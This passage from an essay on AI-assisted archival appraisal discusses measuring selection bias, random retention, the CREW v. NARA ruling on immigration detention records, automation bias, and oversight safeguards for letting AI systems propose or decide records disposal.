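The best defence of AI selection is that people are also systematically biased, and their biases are seldom recorded. An archive can't ask the Grigg committee to reconsider its view of family history, or a retired archivist to judge 10,000 files again with the names changed. But it can run a model on the same task as often as it wants, compare the results across groups, adjust the model and test it again. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because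 every outcome depends on one ranking rather than on the interaction of many.

The claim about people is true, as the destruction of the FBI's files and the landing cards shows. But human biases vary, so a record rejected in one place may be kept in another, while a single model would apply the same bias everywhere. Bone and colleagues cite a large study of US employers, who were on average 2.1 percent less likely to call back black applicants than white ones. The bias differed greatly from one employer to another.

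Alemohammad and colleagues also gave their task to eight experts, whose combined choices looked random and showed no sign of the models' shared favourites. This is weaker evidence of human variety than it seems, because one person completed 41 of the 53 sets. The result held without that person's sets, but only 12 remained.

A model is easier to test for bias than an archivist. Bone and colleagues gave each model 121,600 comparisons, changing only the names and graduation dates that signalled race, gender and age. An archivist could not make that many comparisons, and would remember the first version of a file when judging the second.

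Correcting a model is less straightforward, because training that reduces one bias can increase another. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after the stage of training that teaches them to follow instructions. Before that stage, IBM's Granite 4 was 6.5 percentage points less likely to pick black applicants than white ones, and afterwards it was 1 point more likely. But its bias against older applicants rose from zero to 10 points. Eight of the ten models became more biased against older people, while also getting better at recognising qualifications. An archive therefore has to recheck every group after any change to the model, including groups that had no problem before. These developers were not trying to fix a hiring bias, so the result does not show that a deliberate correction would fail.

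The defence also assumes that the records still exist. An archive can rerun a corrected model on the files it kept, but not on those destroyed under the earlier version. The advantage therefore holds while a system only ranks files or makes proposals, and mostly disappears once disposal begins.

### What an archive can measure

An archive can calculate recall separately for each language, type of record or community. In this invented case, archivists have already judged a sample of files by the archive's chosen standard:

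| Language | Worth keeping | Kept by the system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 846 | 0.94 |
| Welsh | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
| Other | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 908 | 0.91 |

The overall recall looks good, but the system loses half of the valuable files in the smallest group. Te Papa's success rate was also a single figure for all its records.

The main difficulty is the amount of reading. If the sample contains 30 valuable Welsh files and the system keeps 24, the measured recall is 0.80, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.90. And if only 3 percent of Welsh files are valuable, someone has to read about 1,000 of them to find those 30. This is a lot of work but possible, since the archivists who reappraised the FBI's records read nearly 18,000 files.

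The archive also has to identify which group each record belongs to. Software can easily identify a record's language, but identifying its community is harder. In the museum study, guesses from first names were right for 96 of the 100 artists the researchers checked, but for only 18 of the 20 from the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The check included only artists whose names the software could classify.

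An archive can test for some biases without deciding whether a file is worth keeping. It can give the model two copies of a file that differ only in a surname, or a file and its translation, and see whether the scores change. This test cannot detect a bias against a whole kind of record, such as benefit claims, if the model underrates every claim equally.

None of these tests can measure recall for interests that nobody has yet. An archivist in 1979 could have checked whether a system kept enough cables about arms control or Africa, but almost nobody would have thought to check for gay rights. An archive can usefully test a system on subjects that were once neglected, but people have since noticed those subjects, and current models have been trained on text about them.

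### What might reduce the bias

Reweighting means making some errors count for more during training. If a mistake about a Welsh file counts as much as ten about English ones, training will do more to reduce mistakes about Welsh files. Adjusting the cut-off is simpler. In the earlier example, lowering it from 55 to 50 for Welsh files alone would raise their recall from 0.84 to 0.93, the same as for English, but the archive would also keep more worthless Welsh files. Both methods work only for groups that the archive has labelled. Neither helps if earlier archivists threw away the examples or marked them as worthless.

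Using several models may reduce shared error only modestly. In the citation experiment, spreading the choices evenly over all eleven models left 72 percent of the excess concentration. The best mixture left about 55 percent, and the least concentrated model alone left about 60 percent. Changing the instructions also made little difference, because the models' most frequent choices were nearly the same whether they were writing a review or a position piece. Those two tasks are fairly similar, though, and telling one model to look for policy and another to look for effects on citizens might produce more variety.

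Keeping everything that any of the models selects would not solve the problem either. In the citation experiment, all eleven models left out the same 19 percent of the papers they were shown, so this rule would have lost those papers while keeping about four-fifths of the total. If each model had chosen a third of the papers independently, only about 1 percent would have been left out by all eleven.

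Criteria supplied by communities may add something that the models lack. The study of inventions gives this some indirect support. When a question named two rival claimants, only 3.1 percent of answers presented one inventor as settled fact, compared with 11.2 percent when the question named nobody. Part of that drop is trivial, because an answer to "A or B?" will usually mention both. Still, the drop suggests that a model often contains relevant information that its answers leave out until someone mentions the subject. A disability group, for example, could tell an archive which phrases in benefit files indicate a disputed assessment. But a community has to exist and be organised before anyone can ask it, so consulting communities does little for groups that form later.

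Random retention, keeping a random share of the records the system rejects, is the only one of these remedies that requires no guess about what will matter. Suppose an archive selects 300 of 10,000 files and then keeps one in a hundred of the rest at random. That adds 97 files, about a third more. If 200 of the rejected files concern a subject that nobody cares about yet, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them survives.

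The sample also lets later readers measure the loss. If readers in 2060 review 1,000 randomly retained files and want 12 of them, they can estimate that about 1.2 percent of everything the system rejected was worth keeping by their standards. In the meantime, archivists can check the sample for mistakes and use it to correct the training data. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a related proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who wants employers to randomise some decisions so that the same people are not rejected everywhere.

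Many randomly retained files will contain personal details about people whom nobody judged historically important, so the archive would need a legal reason to hold them. Random retention also does little to protect any single record, since a unique file that the system rejects has a 1 percent chance of surviving. If all five offices reject their traces of the same event, a 1 percent sample in each would have only about a 5 percent chance of saving at least one trace.

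## What oversight delegation would require

If an archive keeps a worthless file, it can destroy the file next year. If it destroys a valuable one, no later oversight can bring the file back. A simple rule takes account of this difference. Destroy a record only if

p × V < c

Here p is the chance that the record will later prove significant, V is the value lost if it is gone by then, and c is the expense of keeping it, including storage, format conversion and sensitivity review, plus any harm to the privacy of people named in it.

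Suppose that keeping a file permanently costs £2. These invented figures give the expected loss, p × V, from destroying each of three files.

| File | p | Expected loss if V is £1,000 | Expected loss if V is £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to lunch | 1 in 100,000 | £0.01 | £0.50 |
| Travel claim | 1 in 5,000 | £0.20 | £10 |
| Refused benefit claim | 1 in 100 | £10 | £500 |

The archive should destroy the invitation and keep the benefit claim at either value of V. It should destroy the travel claim if V is £1,000 and keep it if V is £50,000, even though the file is the same in both cases.

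No market sets V, and people disagree about it. A Home Office landing card was worth very little to a historian with passenger lists, but it could have been worth a great deal to someone facing deportation. The value also depends on what other institutions keep. If five offices hold copies of a report, destroying one copy loses almost nothing, so all five offices can apply the rule correctly and still destroy every copy.

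Estimating p is no easier. A system's score can be treated as a probability only after somebody has checked how often files with that score turn out to matter, which takes decades. Suppose a system estimates p at 1 in 5,000 for files on a neglected subject when the true chance is 1 in 250. If V is £1,000, the expected loss is £4 a file instead of 20 pence, so the archive should keep files that the system marks for destruction.

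### Who may approve destruction

American law contains a version of this rule without the numbers. After the public has had a chance to comment on a proposed schedule, the Archivist of the United States must decide whether the records have "sufficient administrative, legal, research, or other value" to justify keeping them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) in *CREW v. NARA*. In Britain, the main check is that the National Archives supervises what departments select.

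Members of the American public can object to a plan to destroy all travel claims after six years, but nobody asks them whether a particular document is a travel claim. An AI system that sorts documents into classes makes its mistakes in these individual classifications, for which the law provides no public notice.

### The immigration detention records

In October 2015, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked NARA for permission to destroy several types of record about people it had detained. Six types later became the subject of a lawsuit:

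- files on allegations of sexual abuse and assault
- reviews of deaths in detention
- files on detainees held apart from others
- weekly monitoring reports from detention centres
- records of calls to a telephone line for questions and complaints
- reports of escapes

ICE wanted to keep the death reviews permanently and the rest for 3 to 20 years. NARA's appraiser recommended destroying the death reviews too, after about 50 years. The appraiser argued that they did not document significant actions of federal officials, the legal rights of US citizens or the national experience. ICE then proposed keeping the death reviews for only 20 years.

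In a four-page memo of June 2017, the appraiser wrote that five of the six types had "little or no research value" but did not explain why. The appraiser gave no view on the research value of the sexual abuse files.

NARA published its notice that July and received about 25,000 comments, a number it called unprecedented. Most supported a petition by the American Civil Liberties Union. In a letter, 28 members of Congress predicted that future scholars would want to know how the country had treated immigrants in this period. NARA lengthened some of the retention periods. It also divided the death reviews into a permanent set and a temporary set, held by different ICE offices.

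In a second round of comments in 2019, two professors at Durham University in England sent NARA a paper they had already written using such records. NARA replied that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future". It did not explain why, and it approved the schedule in December.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued in March 2020 with two associations of historians. A year later, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that NARA's approval was "arbitrary and capricious" for five of the six types. US courts use this term for, among other things, an agency decision that ignores an important part of the problem. The law and NARA's own policy required NARA to consider research value. The policy called for looking at how people were using the records and trying to infer how they might use them later. The judge found no evidence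 that NARA had done either.

NARA argued that research value was one factor among many and that it did not have to explain its view of each. The judge wrote that he might have agreed if nobody had raised the issue, but that NARA had to respond once commenters had made specific points about research value. In an order signed the same day, Mehta (2021) cancelled the approval for the five types and sent them back to NARA for reconsideration.

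The court upheld the approval for the escape reports because the plaintiffs could not point to any comment defending their research value, even though NARA had dismissed it in the same few words. The safeguard therefore worked only for records that someone outside government had defended.

Judge Mehta gave two further reasons for caution. NARA had underestimated the value of immigration records before. Its San Francisco office had acknowledged in 2018 that many sought-after records from the time of the Chinese Exclusion Act no longer existed, because people fifty years earlier had thought the records had little or no future value. The judge also told NARA to consider what the original documents contained that summaries elsewhere did not, as the appeals court had already warned it to do in the FBI case.

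The ruling left NARA free to approve the records' destruction again if it gave better reasons. The plaintiffs had also complained that NARA cited limited resources without estimating how many records there were or what they would cost to keep (c in the rule), but the judge did not decide that point.

### What a machine's decision would have to show

A classifier might produce a verdict of "little or no research value" or a score of 0.03, which explains even less. To satisfy the standard in *CREW v. NARA*, an archive using an AI system would need to show that it had considered present and future research use and had answered the objections people raised. The ruling did not concern AI, so how a court would apply it to a machine's decision is partly a guess.

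An AI system that searched published research for uses of detention records might have found the Durham paper before its authors sent it in. It could also group 25,000 comments by argument so that staff would not have to read the same petition thousands of times. But a summary that ranked arguments by frequency could leave out the professors' letter, which contained direct evidence of research use. Someone would still have to read each distinct argument and decide how to answer it.

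The archive also needs to record the reasons when it makes its decision. The court considers only the information the agency had at that time, so NARA could not wait for a lawsuit and then ask a model to explain an old score. Even reasons written at the time may not be the real ones, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any verdict. Te Papa's model attached reasons and confidence levels to its answers, but some of its early answers named classes that did not exist. An archive can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on and checking whether the verdict changes.

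An archive could probably explain its decisions by group, without writing a long explanation for each trivial file, such as a lunch invitation. For each group, it would state what the files are, who uses such files now, how the system recognises them and how often checks have found the system wrong. Judge Mehta accepted that a lack of research value is sometimes obvious and needs no long explanation.

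### Must agencies keep the system's own scores?

People can review a decision only if the evidence for it still exists. NARA sent federal agencies guidance on AI materials on 21 August 2026. The guidance covers only record-keeping, not whether or how agencies should use AI, and it does not discuss systems that appraise records. But an agency can apply the guidance's tests to such a system, including whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, shared it with others or used it in official business.

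| Material | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Prompts containing the selection criteria | Records, if the agency saves them and uses them officially |
| Scores and proposed verdicts | Records, if the agency saves them and acts on them |
| Logs of what the system did | Records, once the agency captures them and uses them officially |
| Copies of agency records used for training | Records |
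| Code written by or for the agency | Records |
| An unmodified commercial model | Not a record |

A score that puts a file on a disposal list would therefore seem to be a record. NARA's closest example is a search in response to a freedom of information request. An agency may require staff to keep the prompts that directed the search, because it may later have to explain in a legal declaration how it searched. An agency that uses prompts to choose files for destruction surely has at least as much to explain.

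It is less clear how long the agency must keep the scores. The guidance lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records as soon as they have been used to create a later record. An agency could argue that scores are intermediary because they only help to produce the disposal list. But the US National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2017), which covers intermediary records, says they do not document significant decisions or actions.

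The agency also cannot easily call the scores "transitory", the other category with a short retention period. The US National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes from that category anything needed as evidence of decision-making. The better reading is that agencies should keep the scores. However, the score for a single lunch invitation hardly documents a significant decision, and an agency could make the same argument about each of a million scores.

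A log that stays in the AI system is not necessarily a record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. An agency that never examines its system's logs might therefore never have to keep them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions shield their decisions from oversight.

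The logs are small enough that storage costs don't justify discarding them. At one kilobyte per file, a log covering all 1,663,180 files that the Cabinet Office destroyed in July 2022 would take up less than 2 gigabytes. Privacy is a stronger reason to discard them, since a detailed log could repeat personal information from the destroyed files. The agency could leave out names and keep the class, score, reason and model version. Even with this log, it could not rerun the decision if the supplier had withdrawn the model.

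Record-keeping duties also work only if officials obey them. The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official records public property. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Act was unconstitutional, and the White House then narrowed its rules on what staff must preserve. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump* describes the lawsuit that followed. On 20 May, a judge ordered White House officials, though not the president or vice president, to comply with the Act.

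The government appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the appeals judges pressed its lawyer on where the president's authority over his papers ends. The case could reach the Supreme Court, according to *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the acting Archivist took the position that NARA had no obligation to enforce the Act. A different law governs agency records, but the allegation is relevant to them too, because requiring the Archivist's approval protects little if the Archivist does not use the power to refuse.

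### Human approval

Archivists usually respond to the risks of AI by keeping a person involved. Bayeck and colleagues conclude that human intervention will remain critical in appraisal and selection. They based their recommendations on an 81-participant webinar that the International Council on Archives sponsored in 2022. Nearly 19 percent of agencies use AI for freedom of information requests. According to MeriTalk, NARA officials have also warned that AI should not replace human decisions about what to withhold.

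People often defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as approving a disposal list that contains a valuable file. They make errors of omission when they miss something the machine did not flag, such as a valuable file far down a ranked list.

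The effect can be large even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with ratings presented as AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

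If a system wrongly marked 100 valuable files for disposal, a reviewer who caught nine in ten would reduce the loss to 10 files. If reviewers resisted wrong advice only as often as the very experienced radiologists did, about 55 files would be lost, and at the inexperienced radiologists' rate, about 80. Archivists might do better or worse. They would rarely see a wrong suggestion, perhaps one in a thousand instead of the radiologists' 12 in 40, which would make it hard to stay alert.

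Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies in which experts did something close to their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Archivists reviewing their own department's files resemble those experts, but so did the radiologists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

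Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces deference, but it requires them to read the file properly. On a large collection, an archive could do this only for a sample. It could also mix some files already known to be valuable into the disposal list and count how many the reviewers remove. This test would take little effort and would show whether their approval is an effective check on the system.

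A second AI system could do the checking more cheaply, but it can be misled too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. The checking system should therefore not see the first system's verdict. Even then, the two systems might overlook the same things.

Bayeck and colleagues also want archivists to learn to trust AI by experimenting with it on small sets of records. The experiments are a good idea, but trust should not be a goal in itself, since the radiologists had too much of it. Archivists need to know how often a system is wrong and on which records. That need fits better with another of the recommendations, that institutions agree on how to measure success.

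The same recommendations reject any general framework for AI in appraisal because institutions and records differ too much. *Sifting the Digital Heap*, however, calls for a unified framework covering purpose, transparency, human oversight, security and accountability. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because archives can disagree about which records matter and still agree to test a system before it destroys any.

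### Checking the discard pile

Archivists can read a random sample of the files the system has rejected instead of approving every file. If a share q of the rejected files is worth keeping, the chance that a sample of n files includes none worth keeping is (1 − q)^n. That chance is 5 percent when q is roughly 3/n. So if archivists find nothing worth keeping in the sample, they can be 95 percent confident that q is no more than roughly 3/n.

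The reading times below use the Cabinet Office's limit of 200,000 documents a year for one reviewer, or about 800 per working day.

| Discards checked, none worth keeping | Share that could still be worth keeping | In a million discards | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | Under half a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | About 4 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | About 38 days |

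If someone checks 3,000 discards and finds none worth keeping, a pile of a million discards could still contain about 1,000 valuable records. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the system has found. If it has kept 29,000 valuable records, losing another 1,000 would mean a recall of 0.97. But if valuable records are as rare as the historians' choices among the diplomatic cables, the system might have kept only 900, and its recall could be below one half.

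Finding nothing worth keeping in a sample of the whole pile also reveals little about small groups. If 1 percent of the discards are in Welsh, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 is worth keeping, almost 10 percent of all the Welsh discards could be. To check a small group, an archive has to sample it separately.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every valuable file. If she misses half of them, the possible loss doubles. She may also defer to the system if she knows it rejected everything in front of her, so the archive should mix in files the system kept. When she finds a valuable file, archivists can search the pile for others like it before anyone destroys them.

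Sampling can't detect a mistake that the reviewer shares with the system. In 2010 a Home Office official could have read 3,000 landing cards and found none worth keeping by the department's standards. The sample tests only whether the system agrees with people today, who may not have foreseen what others will need.

### Waiting before destroying

A delay between rejecting a record and destroying it gives people time to notice mistakes. If the Home Office had set the landing cards aside in 2010 and kept them for ten years, they would still have existed when the Windrush scandal broke in 2018.

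The rule about p × V changes when waiting is an option. A file might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering, be worth £1,000 if it does, and cost £2 to keep permanently. The expected loss from destroying it is £1, less than the cost of keeping it, so the archive should destroy it if those are the only options. But if storing it for ten years costs 20 pence, and reviewers could by then recognise half of the files that matter, waiting would cost 20 pence plus an expected loss of 50 pence. Human review would add about 18 pence, based on the Cabinet Office's estimate of £2 million for 11 million files. The total is 88 pence, slightly less than the expected loss from destroying the file now.

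The advantage is small and depends on invented figures. It grows if a machine can do the second review cheaply or if later reviewers recognise more of what matters, and disappears if no second review takes place. Data protection law may also limit how long an archive can hold personal files it has already decided not to keep.

During the delay, someone must have the power to reverse the decision. NARA's policy allows reappraisal when there is "compelling evidence" that an earlier decision needs review. In *Request for Withdrawal and Reevaluation of DHS Records Schedules* (2021), more than 80 organisations used that provision and the ruling in *CREW v. NARA* to ask for a new review of other schedules for immigration records. They also cited new reports of abuse in detention, the kind of later event that can change a record's importance. Reappraisal can save only records that still exist, so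 this power does little if an archive destroys files as soon as a system rejects them.

### Reasons and outside reviewers

Recorded reasons can reveal that a decision rests on a false assumption, such as that headquarters holds duplicates. A system can write them with little effort, but only a person or another test can establish whether they are true. They may be most useful for showing outsiders what to challenge.

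Outside reviewers can catch errors that everyone inside an institution shares. The Durham professors knew of a use for detention records that NARA's appraiser had not mentioned, and Te Papa's curator of Māori knowledge raised concerns that affected what information the museum gave its model. Communities may also recognise a significant phrase or name that both the staff and the system would miss.

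This kind of review is slow and costs money. ICE's schedule took more than four years from proposal to approval, and the lawsuit added another year. The court awarded the plaintiffs $60,779.41 in legal fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*. This kind of review also favours records that already have defenders, as the escape reports showed.

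Outsiders cannot comment on a million individual files, many of them confidential. An archive could instead publish the system's criteria, a description of each group of files proposed for destruction, and the system's error rate for each group. A few outsiders with permission to see confidential material could read a sample of the files, much as archivists eventually did with the FBI's files.

### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

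One objection to these safeguards is that they cancel the savings that made AI attractive, and this is largely true of file-by-file approval. Reading a million discards would take one person five years, and a reviewer who skims them will probably defer to the machine more.

The objection is much weaker if the archive checks only a sample. Checking 3,000 discards from each of 20 groups means reading 60,000 files, or 6 percent of the million, which would take one person about 75 working days. The archive also has to label examples to train or test the system, and for a small collection this may take more time than the system saves. But for collections that archives cannot read by hand, this much checking still avoids most of the work.

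A more serious objection is that refusing to delegate also loses records. Files become unreadable as formats go out of use, and messages disappear before anyone reviews them. The volume also keeps growing. According to Melendez, the US National Archives took in another 463 terabytes of digital material for permanent keeping in 2024. A department that waits for perfect human review may preserve fewer records than one that lets a machine do the review and accepts some errors.

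Suppose a backlog contains 1,000 valuable files and neglect destroys 2 percent of what remains each year. After ten years, about 183 of the valuable files would be lost. With a system that has a recall of 0.95, only 50 would be lost, even if the archive destroyed everything the system rejected. On these figures, delegating the decision to destroy is better than leaving the files alone.

But the archive could also use the system to pick out files for proper preservation and leave the rest in the backlog. If the 950 selected files are then safe, neglect will destroy about 9 of the other 50 over ten years. The danger of a backlog is therefore a strong argument for letting AI decide what to rescue first, but a much weaker one for letting it decide what to destroy. The archive still has to pay to store the rejected files, and the law may not allow it to keep them all.

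### Safeguards for each degree of delegation

How much oversight a system needs depends on what happens to the records it does not pick.

| Safeguard | System ranks records | System proposes disposals | System decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person makes every decision | A person judges a sample before seeing the verdicts, then approves or rejects the batch | People approve the criteria and limits in advance |
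| Sampling | Low-ranked files, before anyone destroys them | Every batch, by group | Every batch, by group, with an automatic halt if a sample fails |
| Delay | None while the archive keeps everything | Long enough for a second review | At least as long, because nobody has approved the batch |
| Recorded reasons | Criteria and rankings | Criteria, scores and a reason for each group | The same, plus a log of every file destroyed |
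| Outside review | Comments on the criteria | Comments on the groups proposed for disposal | Notice of the criteria and error rates before the system starts |
| Power to reverse | Anyone can rerun the ranking | Archivists can withdraw files during the delay | The same, and outsiders can ask for a halt |

Light safeguards are enough for ranking only if the low-ranked files are kept. A department that reads the top tenth of a list and deletes the rest has let the system decide what to delete, so it needs the safeguards in the last column.

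United States law also limits what a system may decide alone. The Archivist must decide whether a class of records has enough value to keep, so an agency cannot leave that judgment to software. Software can still sort files into classes the Archivist has already approved for destruction, but if it mislabels a file, the agency could destroy something the Archivist never agreed to destroy. An archive that allows this should limit it to classes in which a mistake would do little harm, and keep a random sample of the files marked for destruction.
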